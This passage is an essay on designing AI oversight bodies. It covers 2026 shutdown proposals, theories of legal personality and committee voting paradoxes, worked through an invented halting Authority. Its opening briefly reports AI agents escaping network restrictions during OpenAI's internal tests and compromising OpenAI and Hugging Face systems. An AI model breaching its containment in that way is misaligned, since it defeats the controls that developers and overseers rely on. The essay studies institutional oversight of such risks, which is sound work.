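# Legal personality and the design of AI oversight bodies

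## What it means to give authority to a body instead of a person

An AI oversight body is an institution that supervises the companies building frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The newest models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. Oversight means checking someone else's work with some power to act on the findings. A food inspector, for instance, can enter a restaurant kitchen, take samples and, in a bad case, close the restaurant. For AI, the practical question is who may order a frontier developer to stop, and whether that power belongs to a person or to an institution.

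The question became urgent in 2026. Between May and July, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks without a human directing each step) got round the network restrictions on OpenAI's internal tests and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers noticed some of the traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until July. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) recount the episode and ask who outside a laboratory could have intervened. They conclude that, for most laboratories, an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

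### Who can order a stop

US federal AI policy relies largely on voluntary cooperation. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes a June 2026 order under which the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" and developers cooperate voluntarily. The order rules out any mandatory licence or permit. In September the president and the leaders of six technology companies signed commitments on internal controls and audits, which are also voluntary, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Yet Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the administration's framework, still unpublished in mid-October, a "de facto" licensing system. Both descriptions can be right, because a company that depends on the government's goodwill may comply with a request even if nobody had the power to order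 it.

Proposals to go further differ on who should hold the power. The Governor of California, in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), recommended in November that "the state" have authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. A bipartisan bill in Congress would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Anthropic and OpenAI sent the governor their own proposals in October, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026). Anthropic wants the state's attorney general to be able to ask a court to pause a model's deployment, internal use or further development, once an independent check has confirmed a risk of catastrophic harm. OpenAI would require developers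 to build emergency shut-off mechanisms and to use them when a threat arises. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded standards body, which Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy discuss in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

The candidates for this authority include a department, a court acting on a prosecutor's request, the developer and a new body. "The state" could mean almost any of the public ones. A governor signing alone and a commission voting can both issue orders of the state, but depending on one is very different from depending on the other.

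### The basic terms

A *legal person* is anything the law treats as able to hold rights, duties and powers in its own name. Lawyers call human beings natural persons to distinguish them from artificial legal persons such as companies and states. When a company owns a building, its directors choose the tenants and sign the leases, but they do not own the building. If a director goes bankrupt, her creditors cannot take it, and the company will still own it after all the present directors have retired. Whether an AI system should itself be a legal person is a separate question, because it concerns the system being supervised rather than the supervisor.

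A *legal power* is the ability, given by law, to change what others may or must do. A landlord can end a tenant's right to stay by serving a valid notice, but an identical letter from a neighbour has no such effect. This difference already matters in AI cases. In September 2026, Florida's attorney general asked for an emergency order to halt OpenAI's model development, as Walker and Lotz (2026) reported in *Florida asks for emergency order to halt ChatGPT development*. The power to grant that order lay with the court.

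A legal power also does not guarantee a physical result, because a developer may be unable to do what an order requires. For example, OpenAI pointed out to California that a developer cannot always switch off copies of a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) it has released for others to run. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw the same distinction between technical control, which is whether anyone can stop a system, and institutional control, which is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that someone should. Institutional control is the subject here, though it is of little use without technical control.

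An *office* is a position with defined powers and duties that continues when its holder changes. The *office-holder* is the natural person who occupies it at a given time. Suppose the office of head teacher includes the power to suspend a pupil. When a head teacher retires, she can no longer suspend anyone, but the suspensions she has already imposed still stand because she imposed them as head.

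Someone has to write down what the position or body is for. A *charter* is the statute, treaty, trust deed or articles (a company's founding rules) that create a body and define its purpose and powers. If a donor leaves money in trust to buy books for a village school, the trust deed is the charter. Trustees who spend the money on a football pitch have gone beyond the charter, even if the village wanted one.

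### The Authority

The worked example throughout is an invented oversight body, the Authority. It is a legal person with three members and a chair, who decide together, so none of them can issue an order alone. Under its charter, it may halt a training run, the long computation that produces a model, when a system has a dangerous capability and inadequate safeguards.

The Authority may order a halt only if a model has dangerous capabilities and the developer has not adequately contained it. Suppose tests midway through a run show that a model can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. If the developer has sealed the model off and can demonstrate that the seal works, the Authority has no grounds to act. If the tests also show the model reaching the open internet, the members and the chair may vote for a halt, and the developer must then stop the run. The Authority may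 not order a halt because a model with no dangerous capabilities is badly guarded, or because the developer's chief executive has insulted the chair. The order is the Authority's even if the chair signs it, just as a lease that a director signs for a company is the company's.

Real proposals come fairly close to this. *All Initiatives*, from California's Legislative Analyst's Office, describes a proposed ballot measure for a commission that would register frontier AI companies, review their plans against harms such as loss of human control, certify them annually, and issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm. The commission could also delay an expansion of a system's capabilities in limited circumstances. The Authority is simpler, with one power and one test for using it.

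The Californian shutdown recommendation has a stricter test. UA.News, citing the Turkish agency Anadolu, reports in *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans will lose control. Their order would take effect at once, though the developer could seek a court injunction against it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. CalMatters reports in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* that the power is meant for cases where a company refuses to contain a system that has gone awry. California currently has no such shutdown power, and the recommendations bind nobody until the legislature acts on them.

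The Authority, by contrast, can step in during training, before anyone has suffered harm, without waiting for an imminent catastrophe or a company's refusal. This power makes the design attractive but also worrying, because a body that acts on what a system *could* do has more room for error and abuse than one that acts on what a system is doing.

The example does not specify the type of charter. A national legislature might create the Authority by statute, several states might create it by treaty, or a company might write it into its own articles. The legal position of the four people would be quite different in each case, even if their power were the same.

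### The case for an impersonal body

The argument below is an attempt to reconstruct what an advocate of the Authority has to believe to favor giving the power to such a body rather than to a governor, a minister or a chief executive. It is not in the words of any one author.

1. The power to stop frontier AI should not depend on one person's will.
2. Law can place powers in an artificial person that outlasts its members.
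3. Law can limit what any member does with those powers.
4. Constitutions permit such a body.
5. The limits hold when office-holders or outsiders resist.

Premise 1 is a judgement about what is desirable. In its favour, one person can be frightened, flattered, bribed, mistaken or replaced, and the stakes are too high for any of these to decide whether a dangerous training run continues. Against it, a single person can decide quickly and cannot shift blame to other members. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want the owner of each decision to be a named individual, "not a committee".

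Even someone who accepts premise 1 might not want the Authority. Anthropic's proposal also avoids giving the power to any one person, because an independent assessor has to confirm the risk, the attorney general has to bring the case and a judge has to grant the pause. It needs no new body with the power to stop anything, and the offices of attorney general and judge outlast their holders just as a commission would. The advocate therefore has to show that a standing body adds something, most likely speed and expertise. A court starts each case from the papers before it, whereas the Authority could follow a training run for months and already know the system when a problem arises. How much that helps depends on how fast the danger develops. The 2026 incident offers support to both sides, since OpenAI's own engineers, with full access, took about two months to recognize what they were looking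 at.

Premises 2, 3 and 4 are claims about law. Companies have long owned buildings, which makes premise 2 look the easiest to defend, but ordering a rival institution to stop its work requires a further kind of power. Premise 3 is about what law *can* do, and a legislature in a hurry may not do it. Londono (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argues that policymakers have moved quickly to restrain AI companies while the government's own power to sanction them faces few clear limits, which puts constitutionally protected expression at risk. This objection does not refute premise 3, but it does show that making a body impersonal does not guarantee limits on its power. An institution with a vague charter can be as arbitrary as a person, and it will last longer. Whether premise 4 is true may depend on the country.

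Premise 5 is a claim about behaviour, so no charter can guarantee that it holds. A charter can forbid a minister to instruct the chair, but the minister may do so anyway and the chair may comply. If premise 5 fails, the other four describe little more than a well-drafted document. The following sections test the premises first against general law and then against actual bodies.

### Personality, independence and limits

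In arguments about oversight bodies, people often use "independent body" to mean any or all of three properties, though a body can have any one without the others. *Separate legal personality* means that the body holds rights, duties and powers in its own name. *Independence from politicians* means that elected officials and their staff cannot direct its decisions or punish its members for them. *Limited powers* means that the charter limits what the body may do and on what grounds.

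A state-owned company can have legal personality without being independent or having meaningful limits on its powers. It owns property and signs contracts in its own name, but the minister may be able to replace the whole board at any time, and its articles may allow any lawful business. An official can also be independent without separate legal personality or meaningful limits. This would be true of an inspector inside a ministry if no politician could instruct her or dismiss her before retirement, and a statute let her order "whatever public safety requires". Her only legal personality would be her own as a human being, her orders would be the ministry's, and she could order almost anything.

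The American government's own AI testing unit has limits but lacks the other two. It sits inside the Commerce Department and was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It evaluates models, largely with the cooperation of the companies that make them, and under the June order it cannot make its approval a condition of release. In June 2026 administration officials told it to stop publishing its assessments, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In November the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) cited two unnamed former officials who said the White House had recently asked the unit's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. Anonymous testimony deserves some caution, but part of the story is public. Members of Congress were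 already asking in August why the public reports had stopped, and the unit's director had lost the job in April within days of getting it. Some people described in the Associated Press article welcome the closer tie because it might bring the unit more prominence and more money than its current $10 million a year. The same article calls the unit "an independent division" of the department, although these accounts suggest it has little independence.

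Each defect needs its own remedy. Making the unit a separate legal person would let it own its computers and sign its own contracts, but a White House official could still call its director. Protecting the director from dismissal would make the call easier to ignore, but the unit would still have no power to halt a training run. In the example, the Authority has legal personality and limited powers. Its independence depends on facts not yet given, above all who appoints, pays and may dismiss its members and chair.

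## Theories of what a legal person is

Premise 2 of the advocate's argument was that law can give powers to an artificial person that outlasts its members. The American philosopher Dewey (1926), in *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality*, starts from the English legal historian F. W. Maitland's description of a corporation as a "right-and-duty-bearing unit". The phrase also fits a human being, and it doesn't specify what kind of thing the unit is. When the Authority halts a training run, four people have met, voted and signed a document. Lawyers and philosophers have disagreed since the thirteenth century about whether such a body is anything more than its members and their actions.

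Their disagreement bears on who can create the Authority, who can abolish it, whether it can have purposes that its members do not share, and whether it owes duties of its own. For example, if the Authority halts a run by mistake and the developer loses $50 million, the Authority might owe the developer compensation, or the four people might, or nobody might.

### Fiction and concession

The *fiction theory* treats the corporation as a useful pretence. Dewey traces it to Pope Innocent IV, who took office in 1243 and held that the Church could not excommunicate a cathedral chapter, the group of clergy that runs a cathedral. He reasoned that a chapter is only a name in law, with neither a body nor a will, so a decree of excommunication had to apply to each of its clergy individually. The theory's best-known defender, the nineteenth-century German jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny, held that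 only human beings are persons by nature, and that law treats a town or a hospital as if it were a person mainly so that it can own property.

A fiction theorist always keeps track of the human beings involved. If the Authority "believes" that a model is dangerous, some people believe it, and if they are mistaken, there is no group mind that knows better. The theory has difficulty when the fictional person does harm. A corporation without a soul cannot be guilty of a wrong, which, as Dewey remarks, leaves it a lot of freedom to act. On a strict version of the theory, the Authority cannot have been careless in halting the run, so the developer must seek its $50 million from the four people. But a different fiction theorist could reach the opposite result. Dewey cites the lawyer Arthur Machen, who observed that anyone who can imagine a corporation as a person can also imagine that this person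 has a mind.

The *concession theory* holds that a corporation has only the powers that the state has granted it. Dewey links the theory to the rise of national states, whose rulers faced guilds, communes and religious orders that claimed the right to govern their own affairs. The rulers' quickest response was to treat every such group as a conspiracy unless it could show a grant from the state. The historians Lamoreaux and Novak quote the classic American statement of the theory, Chief Justice John Marshall's description of a corporation as "the mere creature of law" in the Supreme Court's Dartmouth College judgment of 1819.

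This description fits public bodies well. Four friends can form a club that reviews the kitchens of local restaurants, but only a legislature, or someone it has empowered, can give them a right to enter those kitchens. A legislature can usually take back what it has granted, though, and the Authority's members may decide more timidly because they know it could repeal their statute. The Dartmouth College case shows one exception. The Supreme Court stopped New Hampshire from rewriting the college's charter because it regarded the charter as a contract that the state had to honour. But that protection covered private institutions and left states much freer to reorganise public ones, such as towns. An Authority created by statute would be a public institution.

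A second difficulty with the concession theory is that, if a corporation exists only by grant of one state, it is unclear why the courts of another should let it own property or bring a claim there. Dewey notes that foreign corporations had a hard time under the theory for this reason. An Authority that needed to rent a testing laboratory abroad would at least have to check whether the courts there would recognise it as a legal person.

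Some scholars see no need to distinguish the fiction theory from the concession theory. Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, accepts that they have separate origins but thinks they amount to the same thing: a corporation is a person because a legal system chooses to make it one. Dewey says they have nothing essential in common. Chesterman's view is probably right for a judge applying a statute, but Dewey's distinction is worth keeping when drafting a charter, because each theory helps the drafter notice a different problem. The fiction theory draws attention to who pays when the body does harm, and the concession theory to who can repeal the charter. One can also consistently think that the Authority is as real as a football team and that all its legal powers come from the state.

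### The members and the group

According to the *aggregate theory*, also called the contract theory, a corporation is shorthand for its members and the agreements between them. Chesterman explains that the members could in principle make separate but identical contracts with every outsider, and that the corporate form achieves the same result at a lower cost. The theory is appealingly simple. If a tennis club owes £500 for new nets, it makes sense to ask which members will end up paying, without assuming that the club exists over and above them.

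Dewey offers a thought experiment that challenges the theory. Under the old common law, a married woman could not make contracts. If several married women had nevertheless formed a corporation, it could have made contracts even though none of its members could, so its legal abilities could not be the sum of theirs. The Authority's power to stop a training run likewise cannot be the sum of its members' powers, because as private individuals the chair and members have no more power to stop one than anyone else, even acting together.

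The theory also assumes that the members chose one another and agreed on terms. The Authority's members hold office temporarily, put in no money, and may meet for the first time on the day they start work. An aggregate theorist might answer that the true members are the citizens, on whose behalf the four people act, but the citizens made no actual contract with one another, so the theory would have to rely on an imaginary one.

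Otto von Gierke, a German jurist of the later nineteenth century, took the opposite view. On his *real entity theory*, a group with a common life is already a person before any official recognises it, much as a baby exists before the registrar records the birth. Dewey points out that the quarrel was partly practical, because Germany was drafting its civil code and Gierke wanted German legal traditions to prevail over the Roman ones that Savigny championed. Maitland, who brought Gierke's ideas to English readers, summarised the theory as saying that a corporate body is a living organism with members and a will of its own.

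This view is partly right, because a committee can keep to a policy that each of its members privately dislikes, either because each thinks the others want it or because they have all promised to follow it. (How a group's judgement can differ from its members' is part of the question of who decides when a body acts.) English defenders of Gierke liked to quote the constitutional lawyer A. V. Dicey, who wrote that people who bind themselves together for a common purpose create a body that differs from them "by the very nature of things". Dewey agrees that the body differs from its members, but asks why that should make it a person.

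His best counterexample is the family. For most people it is the closest unity of feeling and will they ever belong to, yet the law does not treat it as a person. The law does recognise a company with one shareholder, no staff and a postal address. A common life therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for legal personality. This is awkward for the Authority, which would begin as a statute and a group of people who did not yet know each other. Maitland leaned towards the real entity theory, but his research supplied evidence against it. He showed how much English groups had achieved through trusts, in which trustees hold property for the benefit of others, without asking the state for legal personality.

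A Scottish case shows what the theory means for a body's purposes. In 1900 most of the Free Church of Scotland merged with another church. A small minority refused to join and claimed the property. The House of Lords awarded it to them in 1904, on the ground that the church held it to support its founders' doctrines. Parliament thought the result unworkable and passed an act in 1905 to divide the property again. Several English writers took up the real entity theory partly in reaction to the Lords' decision, because they thought a living church should be able to change its doctrines. Dewey found this reasoning strange, since a bad decision reached with the help of one theory does not prove a rival theory true.

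Someone who favours the Authority should have some sympathy with the House of Lords. If in ten years all four office-holders had come to believe that frontier AI should advance as fast as possible, an advocate of the Authority would still want its original purpose to bind them. But if the Authority were a living group with a will of its own, its purpose could change with its members' opinions. The theory that treats the Authority as most real may therefore give its original purpose the least protection.

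### Hobbes and the person of the state

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), explains personhood without assuming a group mind or an actual contract among the members. Chapter 16 starts from the Latin *persona*, an actor's mask, and defines a person as someone whose words and actions count either as his own or as those of whomever he represents. An *author* owns an action, an *actor* performs it in the author's name, and *authority* is the right to do so. If a homeowner authorises an agent to sell her house, the sale binds her as if she had signed the papers herself. If the agent only pretends to have her authority, the contract binds only the agent.

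Almost anything can have a representative. Hobbes mentions a church, a hospital and a bridge, each of which may have an overseer who acts for it. A bridge cannot appoint its overseer, so its owner or governor has to, and this arrangement only works under a government that enforces it. The Authority resembles the bridge in that someone else must appoint its chair before it can lease a building or issue orders through that chair.

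Hobbes then applies the idea to the state. A crowd has many wills, so it becomes one person only when each member agrees with every other to authorise the same representative. This representative, whether a monarch or an assembly, is the sovereign. "The unity of the representer" makes the crowd one person, so its members need not be united beforehand.

The historian Quentin Skinner (1999), in *Hobbes and the Purely Artificial Person of the State*, argues that the agreement creates the state as a person and that the sovereign merely represents it, a distinction he thinks many of Hobbes's commentators miss. Skinner calls the state a *purely artificial person*, meaning that it can act only through a representative and, unlike a homeowner with an agent, cannot authorise that representative itself. The individuals who made the agreement authorise the representative instead. Sovereigns therefore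 hold an office with duties and do not own the power they use, so a law made by a king is the state's law. This is the classic form of the claim that sovereign power belongs to neither the ruler nor the ruled. The narrower claim that the Authority's power does not belong to its chair derives from it.

The best argument for such a person is that it can outlast governments and generations. Skinner, in *The sovereign state*, uses Maitland's example of a government that borrows a large sum that will take generations to repay. The debt cannot be the government's, because it survives when the government falls. The people alive at the time could never repay it and will eventually die. Skinner concludes that only the state lasts long enough to be the debtor, and that no other account makes sense of such obligations. That last claim seems too strong. Jeremy Bentham, who attacked the idea as a fiction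 in 1776, could have proposed a rule that each new government must pay its predecessors' debts. But such a rule would have the same effect as treating the state as a person, and would take longer to state.

Scholars still dispute how far Hobbes meant the state to be a fiction. In 1999 Skinner argued that the sovereign's acts are "truly" the state's, unlike an actor's lines, which are not truly Agamemnon's. His *Hobbes and the Concept of the State* (2018) instead describes the state as a person "by Fiction". *Leviathan Inc* (2021) rejects the view that representation by fiction creates the commonwealth. On any of these readings, a developer that receives a halt order must stop.

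The advocate should worry more that Hobbes used his theory to defend absolute rule. He argued that every subject has authorised the sovereign, so a subject who complains of the sovereign's acts is complaining of her own. On Skinner's reading, this argument leaves the crown's powers with no limits at all. Hobbes separated the office from the person about as sharply as anyone has but put no legal restraint on either, so premise 2 of the advocate's argument does not imply premise 3, which is about limits.

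The same chapter does allow for a body with limited powers. Hobbes says people may restrict what a representative can do for them, in which case they own only the acts they commissioned. He did not think subjects had restricted their sovereign in this way, but a legislature can easily restrict an agency, and the Authority's charter does so. If the chair signed an order because a chief executive had insulted her, then on Hobbes's principle the order would be her own act and would bind no one.

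### Asking what follows

*A matter of discretion* counts Dewey among the American scholars whom Gierke and Maitland inspired to rethink the corporation. Dewey eventually recommended that lawyers drop the question of what a corporation really is. In his view, "person" in law "signifies what law makes it signify". Wine is dry in a different sense from sand, so nobody studies sand to classify wine. Likewise, a court can decide whether a company owes rent without first finding out whether the company has a will of its own.

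Dewey looks at the consequences of giving something rights and duties rather than at its inner essence. Trees and molecules behave the same way with or without them, but human beings and organised groups change their behaviour. A company, for example, takes more care if it may have to pay damages. Dewey considers it a question of fact which things respond in this way, but largely a question of wording whether to call them persons.

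Later writers developed this approach. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen regarded every legal person, including human beings, as a set of legal rules that lawyers treat as a single thing. The English philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in his 1953 lecture *Definition and Theory in Jurisprudence*, advised asking under what conditions a statement such as "the company owes her £10" is true in law, rather than asking what a corporation is. Visa Kurki, in *A Theory of Legal Personhood* (2019), treats personhood as a cluster of separate elements, such as the ability to own property or to bring a claim, so an entity can have some and lack others. Chesterman comes close to this view when he writes that an entity either is or is not a legal person, but that what the status includes varies widely.

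These functional accounts fit legal practice better than their rivals. They have less to offer a legislature that is still deciding whether to make the Authority a person, because they explain what follows from the decision and not whether to take it. The legislature has to get its reasons elsewhere, from politics or from experience with similar bodies. The four questions receive these answers:

| Theory | Who can create the Authority? | Who can abolish it? | Can it have purposes its members do not share? | Does it owe duties of its own? |
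|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | The lawmaker | The lawmaker | Yes, those in its charter | Yes for debts, doubtful for wrongs |
| Concession | The state | The state, unless its own law forbids it | Yes, those the state grants | Yes, those the state imposes |
| Aggregate | Its members | Its members | No, only what they agreed to | No, the members owe them |
| Real entity | The group itself | The state can end its legal status but not the group | Yes, the group's own | Yes, including for wrongs |
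| Hobbes, as Skinner reads him | The state, by authorising a representative | The state | Yes, those in its commission | Yes, from acts within its commission |
| Functional | Whoever the legal rules empower | Whoever the legal rules empower | Yes, if the rules bind its members to them | Yes, if the rules impose them |

Only the aggregate theory stands in the way of premise 2, and it is the one that fits a public body worst.

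### Does the choice of theory matter?

Dewey argued that lawyers had used each theory for opposite ends. Some called trade unions real persons to make them pay damages, and others did so to strengthen them against outside control. Some denied that unions were persons in order to weaken collective bargaining, and others to keep union funds out of reach of the courts. If the theories are this flexible, someone designing an oversight body could perhaps ignore them.

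That is nearly right, but it overlooks cases the charter doesn't cover. Suppose the charter has no clause on compensation, and the developer that lost $50 million sues the Authority. A court must then decide whether the Authority is capable of committing a wrong. A judge who follows Savigny will be inclined to dismiss the claim, while one who follows Gierke will be inclined to hear it.

English judges faced a similar gap in the Taff Vale case of 1901, which Dewey lists among the decisions that set off English theorising about groups. Acts of Parliament had allowed trade unions to register and to hold property through trustees, but had not made them corporations or provided for claims against them in their own names. A railway company sued a union in its own name over a strike, and the House of Lords allowed the claim. In 1906 Parliament gave unions broad immunity from such claims. Ideas about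 what a union is may have influenced the outcome while the statutes had a gap, but they hardly mattered once Parliament had legislated. Dewey would add that the judges could simply have asked who ought to bear the loss. The drafters of the Authority's charter can avoid the gap by stating in one sentence whether the Authority can be sued in its own name.

A tied vote is different, because no theory of personality, Savigny's and Gierke's included, has any bearing on it. The Authority has four votes, so it can split two against two. Hobbes observed that a small body with an even number of votes is "oftentimes mute", and that when the choice is between acting now and waiting, a tie amounts to waiting. If the Authority tied while a badly contained model was halfway through training, the run would continue. The remedy is a clause that either gives the chair a casting vote or halts the run for three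 days after a tie while the members reconsider. Hobbes also warned against giving each member a veto, since such a body often cannot act when the stakes are highest, above all in war.

### What personality supplies

One of the oldest uses of incorporation was to keep shared property from having to change hands when a member of the group died. *Common-Law Conception of a Corporation* describes the early difficulty of disposing of such property fairly, which a group avoids if it owns the property itself. Lamoreaux and Novak say that the whole reason for forming corporations was to let an association hold property and go to court under a collective name. They also say that American corporations never received the full rights of human beings. According to Chesterman, personality also typically allows a company to make contracts and take on debt, and exposes it to criminal conviction.

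The benefits for the Authority are mostly practical. It could sign a five-year lease on computers for testing models even if the chair's term ended in two. It could own its test results, employ engineers and take a developer to court for ignoring an order. A developer with a grievance would know whom to name in its claim. The lease, the staff contracts and any halt order still in force would remain the Authority's after all four office-holders had left.

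A public body can manage without most of this if a larger legal person supports it. The US government's AI testing unit, for instance, can rely on the government's property and contracts. Separate personality becomes more useful when the larger person might withdraw its support, but a body's own bank account gives it little protection if a minister decides how much money goes into it.

Legal personality does not make a body independent. A state-owned company with a replaceable board is a legal person, but it is not independent. Personality also does not improve a body's decisions. If three of the Authority's four office-holders misread a safety test, their mistake counts as the Authority's.

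Legal personality does not confer the power to coerce anyone. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, observes that recognition as a legal person remains "in the gift of the state", but states now grant it to almost anyone who completes the required paperwork. They grant the power to issue binding halt orders separately, and much more rarely. OpenAI could register a company called the Frontier AI Halting Authority. The company could rent an office, hire inspectors and sue its landlord, but Anthropic could lawfully ignore any order it issued.

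## Who decides and who answers when a body acts

A halt order is the Authority's own decision, but the four people who vote on it may disagree. The charter therefore needs a rule for combining their judgements into one decision. It also needs to specify who is accountable to the developer and the public if that decision is bad.

### When the votes do not add up

Suppose the chair used to work for the developer and so sits out a case, leaving members A, B and C to decide whether to halt a run. The charter allows a halt only if the model has a dangerous capability and the safeguards are inadequate. Assume that all three would halt any run that met both conditions. A thinks this one does. B thinks the model is dangerous but the safeguards are adequate. C thinks the safeguards are inadequate but the model is harmless.

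| | Dangerous capability? | Inadequate safeguards? | Halt the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

The majority opinions are inconsistent, even though no member has reasoned badly. If the Authority published all of them, the developer would read that its model was dangerous, that its safeguards were inadequate, and that the Authority had no grounds for a halt.

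In the 1980s, legal scholars noticed this puzzle in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) repeats one of their examples, in which three judges must find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and he broke it. One judge accepts both points, another accepts only that the contract was valid, and the third accepts only that the defendant's behaviour would have broken it. Under *conclusion-based voting*, each judge works out the answer alone and the court counts the votes on liability, so the defendant wins. Under *premise-based voting*, the court votes on each point separately and draws the conclusion from the results, so he loses. In the Authority's case, conclusion-based voting lets the run continue and premise-based voting halts it.

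The two rules can give different results even when all the members want the same outcome. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the guard works and they can bear the loss of pay. Each worker rejects a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice, but premise-based voting would approve it because two of the three accept each condition. If the Authority's charter had a third condition, for example that no milder measure would remove the threat, premise-based voting could likewise halt a run that every member wanted to continue.

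Despite this objection, premise-based voting has advantages. One is that it can be more likely to halt a model that should be halted. Suppose each of the three members judges each of the two original conditions correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. If a model is dangerous and badly contained, premise-based voting halts it about 80% of the time, and conclusion-based voting about 70%. If the model is dangerous but well contained, premise-based voting wrongly halts it about 9% of the time, and conclusion-based voting about 7%. Real members would read the same test reports and tend to make the same mistakes, so the exact figures mean little. Still, someone who fears a missed danger more than a needless halt has a reason to prefer premise-based voting.

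Premise-based voting also lets the developer learn why the body acted, which a bare vote would not reveal. If two of three members distrusted its safeguards, the company can improve them. But the rule also rewards insincere voting. B, who does not want a halt, can prevent one by voting that the model is harmless without believing it. Requiring each member to publish reasons on each condition would discourage this, because B would have to defend a false statement while others could see the test results. With that requirement, premise-based voting seems the better choice for a body whose charter lists the grounds on which it may act. Whichever rule is used, the charter should set it before the first vote, because members who can already see which result each rule produces will be tempted to pick the rule that gives the result they want.

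### Why no neutral rule avoids the problem

One might hope for a cleverer voting rule that never produces such conflicts. List and Pettit prove that there isn't one, so long as the rule has to meet three conditions:

- It works for every combination of opinions that the members might hold, provided each member's own opinions are coherent.
- It gives every member's opinion the same weight.
- It treats every question alike. The group's answer to a question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and the same formula applies throughout.

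They also require the group's answers to be modestly rational. The group must take a position on every question, never accept both a statement and its denial, and accept whatever follows logically from the statements it has accepted. No rule can satisfy all these requirements when two or more people vote on two separate claims and on whether both are true.

The votes of A, B and C show why. If every member counts equally and every question is treated the same way, only the number of supporters matters. Two members accept that the model is dangerous, two accept that the safeguards are inadequate, and two accept that these claims are not both true. Since each statement has two supporters, the Authority must accept all three or reject all three. It contradicts itself if it accepts them all. It also does so if it rejects them all, because rejecting the third statement commits it to holding that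 both claims are true, and it has rejected each of them.

Bringing back the chair doesn't help. If the chair agrees with A, each ground passes by three votes to one, but the vote on the halt itself is tied at two each. The claim that both grounds hold then has as much support as its denial, so an even-handed rule must accept both the claim and its denial, or neither.

A real committee avoids this problem by giving something up. Premise-based voting gives up the equal treatment of questions, because the votes on the grounds override the vote on the halt. The committee could also let one person settle any conflict, perhaps subject to appeal. List and Pettit think that company directors often play this role for their shareholders. In the Authority, one person would then decide the hardest cases, which premise 1 of the advocate's argument was meant to prevent.

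The Authority could also require larger majorities. With three linked questions, requiring more than two-thirds of the votes on each guarantees that the group never contradicts itself. For four voters, this means three votes. But the group will sometimes have no answer, and List and Pettit warn that a group which can act only when its members largely agree will usually get nothing done. This is a serious drawback for the Authority, because having no answer, like a tied vote, lets the run continue.

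The remaining practical solution depends on the members' opinions being similar in structure. Suppose they differ only in how cautious they are. The most cautious member accepts both grounds, the next accepts only the danger, and the least cautious accepts neither. Majority voting then gives the middle member's answers, which are coherent. Discussion or appointing people with similar backgrounds might bring the members closer to this pattern. But one reason for having several members is that an expert in computer security and an expert in biology will notice different problems, and such experts may well disagree as B and C do.

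The theorem shows that a committee can guarantee coherent answers only if it is sometimes willing to set aside the majority's view on a particular question.

### Is the Authority an agent?

The same difficulty arises over time. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and its earlier votes limit what it can consistently decide. The Authority might likewise rule in March that the ability to break into well-defended networks is dangerous, and in June that a certain kind of seal is inadequate. If a model with that ability turns up behind that kind of seal in September, the Authority must either accept that it has grounds for a halt or withdraw one of its rulings, even if most members, judging the September case alone, would let the run continue.

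In *Group agency* (2011), List and Pettit argue from such cases that some groups are agents in their own right. On their account, an agent represents its surroundings, has goals, and acts on those representations to achieve its goals. This standard is low enough that a small robot that sets fallen cylinders upright meets it. A group can meet it if its procedures keep its judgements coherent enough to act on, but the impossibility result means that such a group can't simply adopt the majority's opinion on every question. The developer therefore can't always infer the Authority's judgement of the September model from the members' opinions, and would often do better to read the earlier rulings than to poll the members. List and Pettit take this as a reason to treat the group's judgements as real. They still hold that these judgements depend on the members, so if the members had all held other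 opinions, the Authority's judgement might have been different too.

Critics reply that only individuals intend and act. The philosopher Manuel Velasquez argued in 1983 that responsibility for an act belongs to whoever forms the intention and carries it out with her own body. When the Authority halts a run, A raises a hand, the chair signs a document and an inspector delivers it, but the Authority itself doesn't move anything. On this view, premise-based voting is just something the members do together after agreeing to accept whatever conclusion their votes on the grounds imply.

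Pettit dismisses as mysterious the idea, which he traces to Hegel, that some higher force animates a group's members and turns them into a single agent. Townsend, another critic, doubts that he can do so and still hold that the group agent is more than the people in it. Pettit calls corporate persons "made, not born", and Townsend asks who makes them. The answer is fairly plain for the Authority, since the legislature makes it by writing the charter and the office-holders keep it going by following the procedures.

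The critics are right that the Authority's coherence depends on particular people. If B and C refuse to carry out an order that follows from their own votes, no further agent will carry it out for them. List and Pettit are right that the Authority's decisions follow a pattern which the members' separate opinions don't explain. The two sides agree about nearly everything that happens in the meeting room, but they disagree about who is responsible when something goes badly wrong and each person involved has a reasonable excuse. For the critics, nobody is, whereas List and Pettit can hold the Authority responsible. They also think the law should give such groups responsibilities, along with more limited rights than human beings have.

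### Whose acts and knowledge count

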